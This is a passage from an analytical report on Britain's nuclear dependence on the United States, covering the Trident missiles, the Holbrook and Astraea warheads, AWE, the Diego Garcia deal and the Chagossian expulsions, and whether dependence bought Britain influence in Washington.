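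Davey made the most definite proposal in March 2026, that Britain learn to service its existing missiles at home and then replace them with British-made ones in the 2040s. He writes in the Liberal Democrats' *Britain's nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It's time to change that* that this would cost "billions over the next two decades". When reporters pressed him, he acknowledged that he had no estimate for either part of the plan (Particle.news' *Ed Davey Urges UK-Built Nuclear Deterrent to End Reliance on US Support*). Prime Minister Keir Starmer told him in the Commons that he was advocating a plan without knowing what it would cost or how it would work.

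Servicing the missiles at home would be easier for Britain than replacing them. It serviced its Polaris missiles at Coulport, and the 1963 agreement allows domestic servicing. But Britain would need American co-operation to withdraw its share of the missiles from the common pool, and it would still need American parts. A former official told The Economist that building a facility like Kings Bay in Britain would be "extraordinarily expensive". Such a facility would let Britain keep its missiles for longer after an American cut-off, but not replace them.

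Davey argues for building the missile by pointing out that Britain made its own bomb by 1952 and that France maintains its own force. The French example is the better one, because the British bomb was designed to be dropped from an aircraft and Britain has never put its own long-range ballistic missile into service. It gave up its one serious attempt, Blue Streak, in 1960, and most of the engineers who worked on Chevaline retired long ago.

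He also says that the missiles will need replacing in 2042. Blair and Bush did expect the life-extended version to last into the 2040s, but Kristensen and Korda report that it should work until the early 2060s and that a further version should last until the mid-2080s. If they are right, Britain may have to choose in the 2040s whether to join another American upgrade, and the pressure to build a British missile by then comes from doubts about the supplier more than from the missiles' age.

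Even on Davey's timetable, a programme begun in 2026 would take about sixteen years. The Economist thinks the force could survive on its own for only a few years, so Britain would have to keep sending its submarines to Kings Bay until the new missile was ready.

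## How British is the British warhead?

The warhead is arguably more British than the missile that carries it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), a state-owned organisation with sites at Aldermaston and nearby Burghfield, makes the nuclear explosive and assembles the finished weapon. Ministers call the warhead "sovereign", but Dombey writes that Aldermaston has built Britain's bombs to an American design since 1958. How British the warhead is varies from part to part.

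### The parts and where they come from

The nuclear explosive has a fission stage and a fusion stage, and several non-nuclear devices make it work. The arming, fuzing and firing system keeps the warhead safe until after launch and then determines when it explodes. Neutron initiators help start the chain reaction, and the gas transfer system supplies tritium to strengthen it. The aeroshell encloses all these parts.

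In May 2025 an MP asked whether the United States supplied any parts of Britain's current warhead, Holbrook, besides the three kinds of device just described. Eagle (2025) replied for the Ministry of Defence in *Nuclear Weapons* that Britain acquires the aeroshell from the United States "in addition to" the parts the MP had listed.

| Part or task | Source for the current warhead |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive | AWE makes it in Britain; ministers call the design British, and many outside experts think it derives from an American one |
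| Arming, fuzing and firing system | United States |
| Neutron initiators | United States |
| Gas transfer system | United States |
| Aeroshell | United States, under the Polaris Sales Agreement |
| Final assembly | AWE, at Burghfield |

Eagle said that American parts save a lot of money and keep the warhead compatible with Trident. She also said that Holbrook's requirements, design and manufacture are independent. The claim about manufacture can be true only if "the warhead" means the nuclear explosive and the final assembly, since she confirmed that the other parts are American. Ministers are open about the purchases when MPs ask, but "sovereign" covers less than most listeners would assume.

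### How much does Holbrook owe to the W76?

The W76 is the more numerous of the US Navy's two main Trident warheads, with a yield of about 100 kilotons. Neither government has published Holbrook's design, so the evidence that it resembles the W76 is circumstantial. Cullen (2022) gives the fullest account in *Extreme circumstances*, a report for the Nuclear Information Service. Britain appears to have begun receiving technical information about the W76 in 1980, around the time Jimmy Carter agreed to sell it Trident. AWE finished designing Holbrook in 1987 and started production the next year. The two warheads use the same aeroshell, and most estimates give them similar yields. American weapons laboratories have also described the upgraded British warhead in their documents as a British implementation of the upgraded W76.

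A Ministry of Defence official told MPs in 1992 that the British warhead was "not necessarily a direct copy or based solely on the W76". This weak denial leaves open that the W76 was the main source. But the two warheads are known to use different high explosives to compress the nuclear material in the first stage. Aldermaston could not have made that change by copying American drawings, and it could check its work at the Nevada test site.

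Holbrook is therefore most likely a British adaptation of an American design. SIPRI similarly describes Holbrook's nuclear explosive as probably a modified version of the one in the W76. Dombey's wider claim that every British bomb since 1958 has followed an American design is harder to accept, because British scientists developed their own hardened fission trigger for Chevaline.

The upgrade to the current version, the Mk4A, closely followed an American one. AWE replaced non-nuclear parts and finished the upgrade in 2023, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025). Cullen reports that AWE also fitted new high explosives, and that the work extends the warhead's life by about 30 years, to the late 2030s or early 2040s.

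The ministry had presented the switch to the new American fuze as a way to deal with obsolete parts, but the fuze also controls the height of the explosion more precisely, which makes the warhead better at destroying protected targets such as bunkers. Britain gained this capability by buying the replacement part that the US Navy had ordered for its own warheads.

### Astraea and the W93

The British public learned of the country's next warhead in February 2020, when Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, mentioned it in written testimony to the Senate. Twelve days later Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, had to confirm it. The Ministry of Defence has since named it Astraea. Its technical designation is A21/Mk7. A21 is the British warhead, and Mk7 is a new American aeroshell that will also hold the W93, a new warhead for the US Navy.

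The two programmes are running in parallel. When Breaking Defense's *United Kingdom reveals 'sovereign' nuclear warhead name* appeared in 2024, American budget documents scheduled W93 flight tests for 2027–2029. Dombey expects the W93 to be ready by 2034. The ministry says only that Astraea will be available in the 2030s, while Cullen expects it in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Astraea passed its system design review in August 2025, according to *英國逾30年首款核彈頭Astraea亮相 與美國W93/Mk7計畫同步* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of trade reporting.

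Nobody outside government knows what Astraea will cost. The government plans to spend £15 billion on warheads during the current Parliament, but this also covers the upkeep of the Mk4A and new buildings for AWE. The UK Defence Journal reports that Luke Pollard has withheld Astraea's share on national security grounds. Defence Industry's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026) gives a ministry projection of about £1 billion for research and development over the next decade, excluding production. Cullen uses the American planning estimate for the W93, equivalent to £10.9–12.6 billion in 2022, as a rough guide to the total.

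Parliament used to get more information than this. RUSI's *The UK's New Nuclear Warhead* reports that in the late 1980s the Commons Defence Committee took detailed evidence on Holbrook and on delays at Aldermaston. In June 2026 ministers wrote to a Lords committee about a new Commons committee that would examine nuclear spending and programmes (Jarvis and Campbell (2026), in *Letter to the Chair*).

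### Who decides what the warhead must do?

In November 2025 an MP asked whether the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had played any role in researching, designing or developing Astraea. Pollard (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, did not answer yes or no, but said that Britain was working with the US Navy and the American nuclear weapons agency to keep the warhead compatible with Trident, and that the "requirements, design and manufacture of the warheads are sovereign to each nation". Two months earlier, according to 葉, British specialists had completed an experiment for the programme at Los Alamos. This does not make the design American, but it would have made a plain "no" hard to defend.

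Dombey makes a different charge, that "no one in Britain played any part in choosing the parameters of the W93". He offers no evidence, and what is publicly known about the programme suggests he overstates the case. Since 2016 the two countries have worked on the Joint Technology Demonstrator, a project to develop technology for future warheads. A joint memorandum by the Pentagon and the US Department of Energy, leaked in 2020, gave support for the British warhead as one of five specific reasons for building the W93. Cullen concludes that Britain probably has some input into the American design but no power to decide it.

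Dombey also urges Britain to withdraw from an agreement to buy the W93, but ministers have indicated in their answers that there is no such agreement. The British weapon will use the American aeroshell and some other American parts, but AWE will build the warhead. Angus Lapsley, a senior Ministry of Defence official, described the outcome in 2021 as "a U.K. warhead and an American warhead" (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021)).

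Pollard and Dombey are talking about different things, since Britain could in principle set every requirement for Astraea and have no say over the W93. In practice, American decisions about the W93's size, shape and balance settle much of Astraea's design, because Astraea must fit inside the Mk7 and, by Cullen's account, have the same weight distribution as the W93. British officials can still choose the explosives, the safety features and, within limits, the yield.

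The warhead's yield may be the best public test of the ministers' claim. Cullen expects the W93 to be more powerful than the W76, partly because American commanders want to be more confident of destroying all the targets in their war plans. He thinks Astraea will probably be more powerful too. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* restates the British policy of keeping only the minimum destructive power needed for a credible deterrent. If Britain ended up with a much more powerful warhead and ministers could give no British reason for it, that would be good evidence that the requirement had come from Washington.

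Dombey's argument about the timing is stronger. He argues that Britain does not need a new warhead and is replacing Holbrook because the US Navy wants a new one in the mid-2030s. Officials and independent analysts quoted in Höller's *UK ratchets up nuclear spending* (2026) consider replacement necessary, but their reason largely supports him. Holbrook has to remain certified for flight in an aeroshell shared with the US Navy, so AWE cannot keep refurbishing it indefinitely once the Americans move to the W93. Holbrook's age would eventually force a decision anyway, but the American programme strongly influences when Britain has to make it, and makes another refurbishment a poor option.

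### The 2020 budget fight

Early in 2020 the Trump administration asked Congress for $53 million to begin work on the W93 warhead, about two years sooner than planned. In April Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, wrote to members of the armed services committees that their support was "critical to the success of our replacement warhead program", according to War on the Rocks. He added that the long-term viability of the British deterrent and NATO's future as a nuclear alliance depended on it. In *UK government lobbies congress over new nuclear warhead*, CND called the letter an unprecedented intervention in a congressional debate.

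House appropriators still removed the money, and Congress left it out of a stopgap budget. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, warned that if the W93 were "zeroed out, we couldn't support the U.K." with non-nuclear parts and science as planned under the two programmes (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 36*). In London, the MP Martin Docherty-Hughes suggested to Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the Ministry of Defence's top civil servant, that the next US president might scrap the W93 programme. Lovegrove said it was too early to estimate what the British warhead would cost even if the American one went ahead (Nukewatch's *US nuclear warhead standoff 'has significant implications for UK'*).

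Congress eventually approved the full $53 million, over the opposition of some House Democrats. Whether Wallace's letter changed any votes is unknown.

The sum was less than half of one per cent of what Britain now plans to spend on its own warheads in a single Parliament, yet a British minister lobbied a foreign legislature for it. He and Lord both wanted the money, so they had reason to describe a refusal in the worst terms. A one-year delay would probably have done Britain little harm, since the Mk4A had well over a decade of life left.

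Cancellation would have been much more serious. The US Navy budgets for the Mk7 separately, but it would have had little reason to develop an aeroshell for a warhead that Congress had rejected. Britain would have had to keep Holbrook in the old aeroshell for as long as the Americans supported it, or pay to develop a new one alone. Britain had been in a similar position with Skybolt. Neither treaty would have helped, because the United States had not promised to build a warhead of its own.

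### What the Atomic Weapons Establishment can do alone

AWE designs, makes, maintains and dismantles British warheads, and the ministry says no other organisation in Britain has the knowledge to do this. AWE employs about 9,500 people, including 3,800 scientists and engineers. If American help stopped, it could still inspect the existing warheads, maintain their nuclear parts and judge whether they would work.

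Astraea will be the first British warhead to enter service without a nuclear test explosion. AWE instead relies on computer models, which its scientists check against past test results and new experiments. Its Orion laser at Aldermaston heats tiny samples to up to 10 million degrees. In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists compress warhead materials with ordinary explosives and take X-ray pictures of the moving material.

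Britain no longer plans to do all its hydrodynamic work at home. In 2010 it cancelled its own planned facility and joined France in building EPURE, near Dijon. The two countries carry out their own experiments there and keep their warhead programmes separate. In December 2025, according to 葉, scientists at EPURE carried out the world's first hydrodynamic experiment to take X-rays along three axes. Sharing the site meant Britain did not have to build its own and relied less on American laboratories, but it added a second foreign partner.

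Replacing the American parts would be harder. Eagle presented buying them as a way to save money, which implies that Britain could make its own if it had to. Cullen warns that substitutes might add substantially to the warhead's cost, and that officials might consider it less reliable because AWE would struggle to show that every new part would work throughout the weapon's life. He also suggests that the ageing of parts already in service may give British warheads a shorter life than American ones. AWE therefore gives Britain a good deal of procurement independence for the nuclear explosive but little for the equipment around it.

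The nuclear explosive is also the one part Britain must make itself. American factories can supply missiles and aeroshells, but the United States is not allowed to hand over a finished warhead. If Aldermaston lost the ability to make one, Britain would eventually have American missiles but no warheads for them. Even while the existing warheads lasted, a prime minister would have to rely on another government's assurance that they worked.

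AWE's competence also gives American scientists a reason to keep talking to British ones. Officials regard expert checking of each other's work as Britain's main contribution, and it has become more valuable now that neither country can settle a disagreement with a nuclear test. AWE's Orion laser, for instance, was designed to complement a larger American one, the National Ignition Facility.

Cullen also describes a possible case of the Americans using British work. In 2019 the United States began producing a lower-yield version of the W76, within a year of announcing it. He infers that it copied an arrangement proven in Britain's last Nevada test, in 1991, when the British exploded their warhead at reduced yield. The speed of the American programme fits his theory, though neither government has confirmed it.

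Keeping these skills requires regular work, and Cullen argues that this, more than any military need, is why both countries are building new warheads. If he is right, Dombey's objection that Holbrook is powerful enough addresses only part of the purpose, because Britain would also be building a new warhead to keep people who can design one. That is a defensible reason, but ministers have not offered it as the main one.

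The factories are in worse shape than the science. Until 2021 a consortium that included Lockheed Martin, the American maker of Trident, ran AWE under contract. The government then took back direct control, partly because of poor performance and partly, Cullen believes, to have a firmer hold on the new warhead programme.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* reports that the new assembly plant at Burghfield is more than seven years late and that its cost has risen from £0.8 billion to about £2.2 billion. The cost of a plant for enriched uranium parts, begun in 2003 and due in 2016, rose from £634 million to £1.7 billion before AWE merged it into a larger scheme. These delays threaten Astraea's timetable regardless of what Congress does. In 2026 the ministry bought another 139 acres beside Aldermaston, where AWE now wants to rebuild and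 expand its main complex (CND's *Billions to be spent on Britain's nuclear bomb factory* (2026)).

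## What did Britain pay in money, bases and territory?

Britain paid the United States little for the development of its missiles. Its larger contributions were a submarine base in Scotland, crews for air defences, and an island in the Indian Ocean whose inhabitants it removed. The missile agreements cover only part of this. The two governments agreed the rest in side-deals and hid at least one of them from the British Parliament.

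| What Britain gave | Agreed | Standing | Amount and price basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research levy on Polaris | 1963 | In the treaty | 5 per cent of the American contract price at the time of purchase |
| Development payment for Trident II | 1982 | In the terms of sale | $116 million, a sum fixed in 1982 |
| Submarine base at Holy Loch | 1960 | Side-deal linked to Skybolt | No price attached |
| Use of Diego Garcia | 1966 | Published agreement with an undisclosed side-deal | Sites free of charge; Britain got up to £5 million off the Polaris levy, in the money of the time |
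| Air-defence crews at American bases, and a larger base on Diego Garcia | 1980 | Undertakings linked to Trident I | Part of the return for a development charge about $300 million lower, on 1980 estimates |
| Two amphibious ships kept in service | 1982 | Undertaking linked to Trident II | A further cut in the development charge |
| Support for American foreign policy | – | Alleged; not a term of either missile sale | None |

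### The research levy

The Nassau statement did not settle who would pay for developing Polaris. The United States had offered Skybolt at production cost and paid for its development itself. In January 1963 a British mission learned that the Americans expected Britain to contribute to the development of Polaris, with payments backdated to the start of the year. They were developing the A3 version of the missile and expected the cost to pass $700 million by 1968.

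Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, objected. Robert McNamara replied that Congress would not accept a deal that left the whole burden on the United States. Harold Macmillan refused to pay an open-ended share and instead offered an extra 5 per cent on the price of each missile. He also had his ambassador warn John F. Kennedy that the British government would probably fall if the Nassau deal collapsed. Kennedy remarked that he had heard more generous offers but accepted. McNamara then applied the levy to the fire-control and navigation equipment as well, which added about £2 million.

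The 5 per cent levy covered very little of the $700 million development cost. On equipment worth £100 million, for example, Britain would have owed £5 million, or $14 million at the exchange rate in force until November 1967, which is 2 per cent of the development cost. The real share must have been below 7 per cent, because even a levy on the whole original Polaris programme, which cost Britain about £330 million in the money of 1963–72, would have been only £16.5 million, or about $46 million. Much of that spending went on British submarines and warheads, which carried no levy.

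### The price of Trident

British negotiators hoped to buy Trident I on the same terms as Polaris, but a 1976 American law required foreign buyers to pay a share of development costs in proportion to their purchases. By 1980 estimates, Britain would owe about $400 million, compared with about $100 million under the Polaris levy.

The president could waive the difference if he found that this served American interests, and Jimmy Carter's officials wanted something in return. They suggested that Britain raise its defence spending by the same amount, or pay for the American troops who would man anti-aircraft missiles and cruise-missile sites in Britain. In June 1980 Margaret Thatcher and Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, settled on $2.5 billion for the missile system plus the 5 per cent levy. Britain would also provide crews for the Rapier anti-aircraft missiles protecting American bases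 in Britain, and accept a larger American base on Diego Garcia.

Britain therefore paid about a quarter of the normal development charge and made up some of the rest in kind. Britain also got some benefit from its promise to provide air defence for the bases, since an attack on them would have been an attack on Britain.

When Britain switched to Trident II in 1982, the Americans reopened the terms. They disliked the cuts Britain had made elsewhere in its forces to pay for Trident, and wanted it to keep the aircraft carrier HMS Invincible. They settled for Britain keeping two amphibious ships, HMS Fearless and HMS Intrepid, and reduced the development charge in return. Britain paid a fixed $116 million, or $2 million for each of the 58 missiles it eventually bought. Under the old levy, it would have paid that much on purchases of $2.32 billion. Trident II was the more expensive missile, so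 the fixed payment was probably the better deal for Britain.

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands a few weeks after the two governments agreed these terms, and both ships took part in the British landings, so Britain itself benefited from this concession.

### Holy Loch

Macmillan and Dwight Eisenhower reached their understandings on Skybolt and Holy Loch at the same talks in March 1960. The first Polaris missiles had a range of about 2,200 kilometres, so American submarines had to patrol fairly close to the Soviet Union. A base in Scotland saved them an Atlantic crossing at each end of a patrol. It also put a likely Soviet target about 40 kilometres from Glasgow.

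The United States cancelled Skybolt less than two years after its submarines began using Holy Loch, but it kept the base there until 1992. Britain could have threatened to close the base in 1962, but by then Macmillan wanted Polaris, and expelling the American Polaris submarines would have undermined his request.

### How Britain detached Diego Garcia

Diego Garcia is the largest island of the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain governed as part of its colony of Mauritius. From 1959 the US Navy planned to secure islands in the Indian Ocean in case it needed bases there. It chose islands with "unquestioned UK sovereignty and a negligible native population", according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations (Moorer)*, written around 1970.

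In early 1964 the two governments agreed that Britain would pay to separate the islands from its colonies and the United States would pay for whatever it built. A year later Britain asked the Americans to cover half the cost of separation. Britain expected to spend up to £10 million, made up of £5.5 million for Mauritius, £3 million for the Seychelles, which would also lose islands, and £1.5 million for private landowners. In June 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, recommended to McNamara that the United States pay half, about $14 million, by waiving part of the Polaris levy (*Letter From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (McNaughton)*). McNamara approved.

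This method suited both sides. The Pentagon did not need to request the money from Congress, which had already refused to fund a station on Diego Garcia because the United States had no firm rights to the site. Britain did not have to show a payment from Washington in its accounts.

McNaughton made it a condition that Britain keep up its military responsibilities east of Suez. In January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw most of its forces from the region. The Americans already had their island, but the British presence they had also been paying for shrank to a small liaison staff.

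Britain created the British Indian Ocean Territory in November 1965. Mauritius, then still a colony, accepted £3 million in compensation, according to *British Indian Ocean Territory*, a secret British background note.

The two governments settled the terms of use in notes exchanged in London on 30 December 1966, which the United Nations Treaty Series published as *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement concerning the availability for defense purposes* (1967). The territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty", and Britain provides the sites "without charge". Both governments must approve any new facility in principle before either builds it. The agreement had an initial term of 50 years, and because neither government gave notice to end it, it continues for another 20, until December 2036.

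The published notes do not mention Polaris. The two governments also drew up secret minutes and notes, which appear in The Chagos Archive's *US-UK 1966 Exchange of Notes for Diego Garcia* (1966).

### The hidden discount

British ministers took steps to keep the discount from Parliament. The chancellor of the exchequer told colleagues that the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for the Commons, had agreed to leave it out of the relevant estimates. Treasury officials also drafted a statement that the United States had made no direct payment towards the costs, which was literally true but misleading. In a February 1970 telegram quoted by the Office of the Historian, the American embassy reported that the Foreign Office feared exposure, "having well and truly cooked its books vis-à-vis Parliament".

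In October 1975, the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked in Parliament about a link between Polaris and Diego Garcia. Roy Mason, the defence secretary, replied that the United States had met half the cost of setting up the territory, up to £5 million, by waiving research charges on Polaris (Hansard, 1975). Robin Cook then asked whether this had varied the Polaris contracts, and William Rodgers, a defence minister, said it had not changed the terms of the 1963 agreement (Hansard, 1975). Rodgers was correct, because Britain still owed the charges in principle and the Americans had chosen not to collect part of them.

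Britain had held a binding contract for Polaris, with the levy already fixed, for more than two years before McNamara approved the discount, so it did not get the missiles in exchange for the islands. The discount, worth up to $14 million (£5 million), paid for half of a territorial transaction that the Americans wanted for other reasons. If Britain used the full amount, the waiver cancelled at least 30 per cent of the levy it owed on the original programme, and perhaps nearly all of it.

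### The removal of the Chagossians

The islanders lived mainly by working on coconut plantations. In the secret background note, British officials called them "essentially a migratory labour force" that at times reached 1,500. In a paper published by the Office of the Historian, American officials described the people of Diego Garcia as "non-indigenous copra workers" and said that if Washington approved the base, Britain was "obligated at our request to remove these workers".

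Describing the islanders as contract workers suited both governments, because moving such workers would raise fewer questions at the United Nations than expelling a settled population. The description was false for many islanders, whose families had lived there for generations. The published notes refer only to "administrative measures" that Britain might need time to take before the Americans could use an island.

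In July 1968 the United States told Britain that it had decided in principle to build a modest facility on Diego Garcia for $26 million, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1968). Congress at first refused to fund it, and the US Navy then proposed a plan that put more emphasis on communications. Britain removed the inhabitants of Diego Garcia in 1971 and those of the remaining Chagos islands by 1973. *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says Britain evicted as many as 2,000 people. Most went to Mauritius or the Seychelles.

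Britain's other contributions cost its taxpayers money or exposed the country to risk, but the Chagossians lost their homes, and neither government had asked them.

### Who owns the island now?

Britain still administers the Chagos Archipelago, though in May 2025 it signed a treaty to give the islands to Mauritius. The International Court of Justice had advised in 2019 that Britain should end its administration of them. Under the treaty, Mauritius would gain sovereignty and Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, at a minimum of about £120 million a year. The US government supported this at first. Westminster Brief's *Diego Garcia Military Base* reproduces a British minister's statement to the Commons that the treaty had the "full-throated support" of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state.

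Donald Trump turned against the treaty in January 2026, calling it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" during his quarrel with European leaders over Greenland. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) also attributes the American change of mind to Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations against Iran. Britain later allowed American bombers to fly limited defensive missions from there. The bill to implement the treaty ran out of parliamentary time in the spring, and in September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that Britain "can't go ahead without American support".

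In a motion quoted in Westminster Brief's *British Indian Ocean Territory*, opponents in the Commons had already argued that the handover would breach the 1966 notes. Under the notes, the territory shall remain British, but the two governments can change their own agreement. The objection therefore had little force while Washington approved of the treaty, and has much more now that it no longer does. The opponents also put the cost at £34.7 billion. Ninety-nine payments of £120 million come to only £11.9 billion, so the higher figure probably includes a century of inflation. Britain has not yet had to pay, because the treaty is not in force.

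Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reports that in November Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor as prime minister, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement" and agreed with Navin Ramgoolam, the Mauritian prime minister, to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Ramgoolam has set December 2026 as his deadline for a roadmap and reserves the right to use other legal means after that. Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* also reports that the Court of Appeal in London rejected a Chagossian challenge to the government's failure to reconsider the islanders' right to return before any transfer.

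The base on Diego Garcia has stayed in operation throughout. About 2,500 people serve there, most of them American. The 1966 discount on Polaris cost the United States $14 million. Sixty years later, Britain still needs American approval to give up the territory.

### What the United States gained besides money

The United States gained most from the bases. In 1980 the Pentagon began expanding its base on Diego Garcia, which it expected to cost more than $685 million by the end of fiscal year 1986, according to *Further Improvements Needed In Navy’s Oversight And Management Of Contracting For Facilities*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. That sum was more than twice the development charge the Pentagon had given up on Trident I. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made the island more valuable, and Britain might well have agreed to the expansion without the missile sale. American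 forces later used the base in their wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The island also had a nuclear purpose. The US Navy argued around 1970 that communications there would let its missile submarines operate in the Indian Ocean under the same control as in the Atlantic and Pacific. The Soviet Union would then have had to prepare for missiles from almost every direction.

American weapons scientists got test data and second opinions from Britain through the 1958 agreement rather than the missile sales. These British contributions are hard to price, but they included results from designs the Americans had not paid to develop.

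British orders also lengthened the production runs for Polaris and Trident, which spread the factories' fixed costs over more missiles. The saving was small because the US Navy bought far more missiles than Britain did. The prospect of a British order had not been enough to stop the US from cancelling Skybolt.

British governments have long argued that their nuclear force also helps the United States by giving NATO a second centre of decision. A Soviet leader who believed that the United States would not risk its own cities for Europe would still have had to consider what Britain might do. Kennedy's officials rejected this view, but later American governments accepted it. In the Ottawa declaration of 1974, the United States and its allies recognised that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrent, although France had not bought its missiles from America.

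## Did dependence buy Britain influence in Washington or cost it freedom?

In January 1958, five months before the two governments signed their agreement, a Foreign Office paper discussed "The Dangers of Becoming an American Satellite". The officials wrote that Britain already relied heavily on American support and that "it would be surprising if the United States did not exact a price". They added that the more Britain relied on that support, the more it would suffer if the Americans withheld it. Historians, officials and critics still disagree about whether Britain had to give anything up for American support, and about what it got in return.

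### Deference, influence or neither

Critics say that Britain defers to the United States in return for nuclear supply. Plesch (2006), in *The Future of Britain's WMD*, quotes the Foreign Office paper from a book by the historian John Baylis, and argues that American supply compels Britain to broadly support American foreign policy. Dombey calls the nuclear relationship "subservience". Some insiders have said similar things. Sir Frank Cooper, the Ministry of Defence's top civil servant when Britain chose Trident, thought the Americans had undue influence over British defence policy. Clive Ponting, a former official in the same ministry, thought that calling Britain a "client state" was a bit strong but "not far short" of the truth.

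Others believe that nuclear supply gave Britain a hearing in Washington. Harold Macmillan called his policy "interdependence", and Baylis uses the same word for what Britain sought in the 1958 agreement. Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, writes in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (Defense One, 2026) that nuclear collaboration has kept Washington engaged with British security for decades.

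Another possibility is that nuclear supply has had little to do with the rest of British policy. Michael Quinlan, the Ministry of Defence official who defended the Moscow criterion, accepted that Britain lacked procurement independence but held that it had operational independence. That would be compatible with an independent foreign policy, but it does not prove that Britain had one. *The British Nuclear Experience* (2015), by Baylis and Kristan Stoddart, explains British nuclear decisions largely by the decision-makers' beliefs and sense of identity, which gives American pressure a smaller role.

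If nuclear supply gave Britain influence, the record should show that Washington changed course when Britain objected, and did so more readily than for other allies. If supply limited Britain's freedom, the record should show that British governments gave way on matters they cared about, especially when they needed an American decision on missiles or warheads. If supply was separate from the wider political relationship, political quarrels should not have disrupted nuclear work.

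| Case | What Britain wanted | What Washington wanted | Was nuclear supply mentioned? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Control of the canal and the fall of Egypt's leader | An end to the invasion | No known threat; neither treaty existed yet | Britain withdrew |
| Vietnam, 1964–68 | To stay out of the fighting and keep American support for the pound | British troops, even a token force | Not in the known bargaining | Britain sent no troops and received Polaris |
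| Year of Europe, 1973 | A joint European reply to American proposals | Direct talks with Britain, and help in the Middle East | Yes, according to research in American records | A short interruption, then renewed help |
| Falklands, 1982 | Help in retaking the islands | A settlement between two friendly countries | No known link | Washington mediated, then backed Britain |
| Iraq, 2003 | United Nations approval for a war | Allied troops and political support | No known link | Britain joined without the approval it had sought |
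| Iran, 2026 | To stay out of offensive strikes | Use of British bases | British politicians raised it; no known American threat | Britain refused, then allowed limited use |

### Suez and Vietnam

The United States used money and oil to force Britain to give up its Suez operation, which the British cabinet considered vital. The pound was under heavy pressure, and Washington would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. Many British politicians concluded that they should never again stray so far from American policy. They drew that lesson before the nuclear treaties, so nuclear supply cannot have created all the deference that critics attribute to it.

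Harold Wilson nevertheless refused Lyndon Johnson's repeated requests for troops in Vietnam. Wilson had a tiny majority until 1966 and a party that disliked the war. He supported the Americans in public, but dissociated Britain from their bombing of oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966. American officials looking for a way to press him thought of the pound. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested in July 1965 that a British brigade in Vietnam would be worth a billion dollars when sterling was in trouble. The United States helped rescue the currency that September without getting the brigade. Robert McNamara had approved the secret discount on Polaris only a few weeks before Bundy wrote.

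The reduction in American help with British warheads between 1963 and 1971 was probably not a punishment over Vietnam, since it began before American combat units arrived there in 1965. A 1987 British memorandum, reproduced by Nonpro Archive, connects it with the halt in British testing. Plesch dates the main cut to the early 1970s and attributes it to Labour's decision not to build a new weapon. On either account, the Americans lost interest because Aldermaston had less to offer.

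### The exception of 1973

The 1973 quarrel between Washington and Edward Heath's government is the best evidence that the United States has used nuclear co-operation for leverage. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later also secretary of state, declared 1973 the "Year of Europe" and proposed a new statement of Atlantic principles. Heath had just taken Britain into the European Community and wanted its nine members to answer together. Kissinger had expected to settle matters with London first, as his predecessors had. In October the two governments also disagreed over the Arab–Israeli war, and Heath was reluctant to let American aircraft use British bases.

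The historian Thomas Robb argues in *A Strained Partnership?* (2013), a study of British and American records, that the United States temporarily suspended intelligence and nuclear co-operation to make Heath more amenable. Heath's ministers were choosing how to upgrade Polaris at the time and needed answers from Washington. Robb thinks the pressure worked on Heath, but that similar pressure after 1974 did much less to dissuade Wilson from defence cuts.

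The interruption was short, and the United States went on to help with Chevaline. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in October 2025 that the Year of Europe was one of several crises that common interests had outlasted. He is right about the recovery, but the episode also shows that an American government can let a diplomatic quarrel disrupt the nuclear relationship while leaving both treaties in place.

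### What Thatcher could and could not get

Argentina invaded the Falklands three weeks after Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan agreed the sale of Trident II. Caspar Weinberger, who had set out the terms of that sale, quickly sent Britain fuel and modern air-to-air missiles. Other American officials valued Argentina as a partner against communism in Latin America, and Washington openly sided with Britain only after mediation failed at the end of April. Sir Peter Westmacott, a former ambassador to Washington, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that the Americans had been "at best" neutral on the islanders' right to self-determination (*The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025).

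Weinberger's sympathies and the two navies' long habit of working together are enough to explain the help, though the Trident sale may have added to the goodwill. The sale did not make Thatcher compliant. When Reagan telephoned at the end of May to urge a settlement before Argentina's complete defeat, she refused, and the sale still went ahead. It also did not guarantee that Reagan would consult her. In October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, over her objections and with only a few hours' notice to her.

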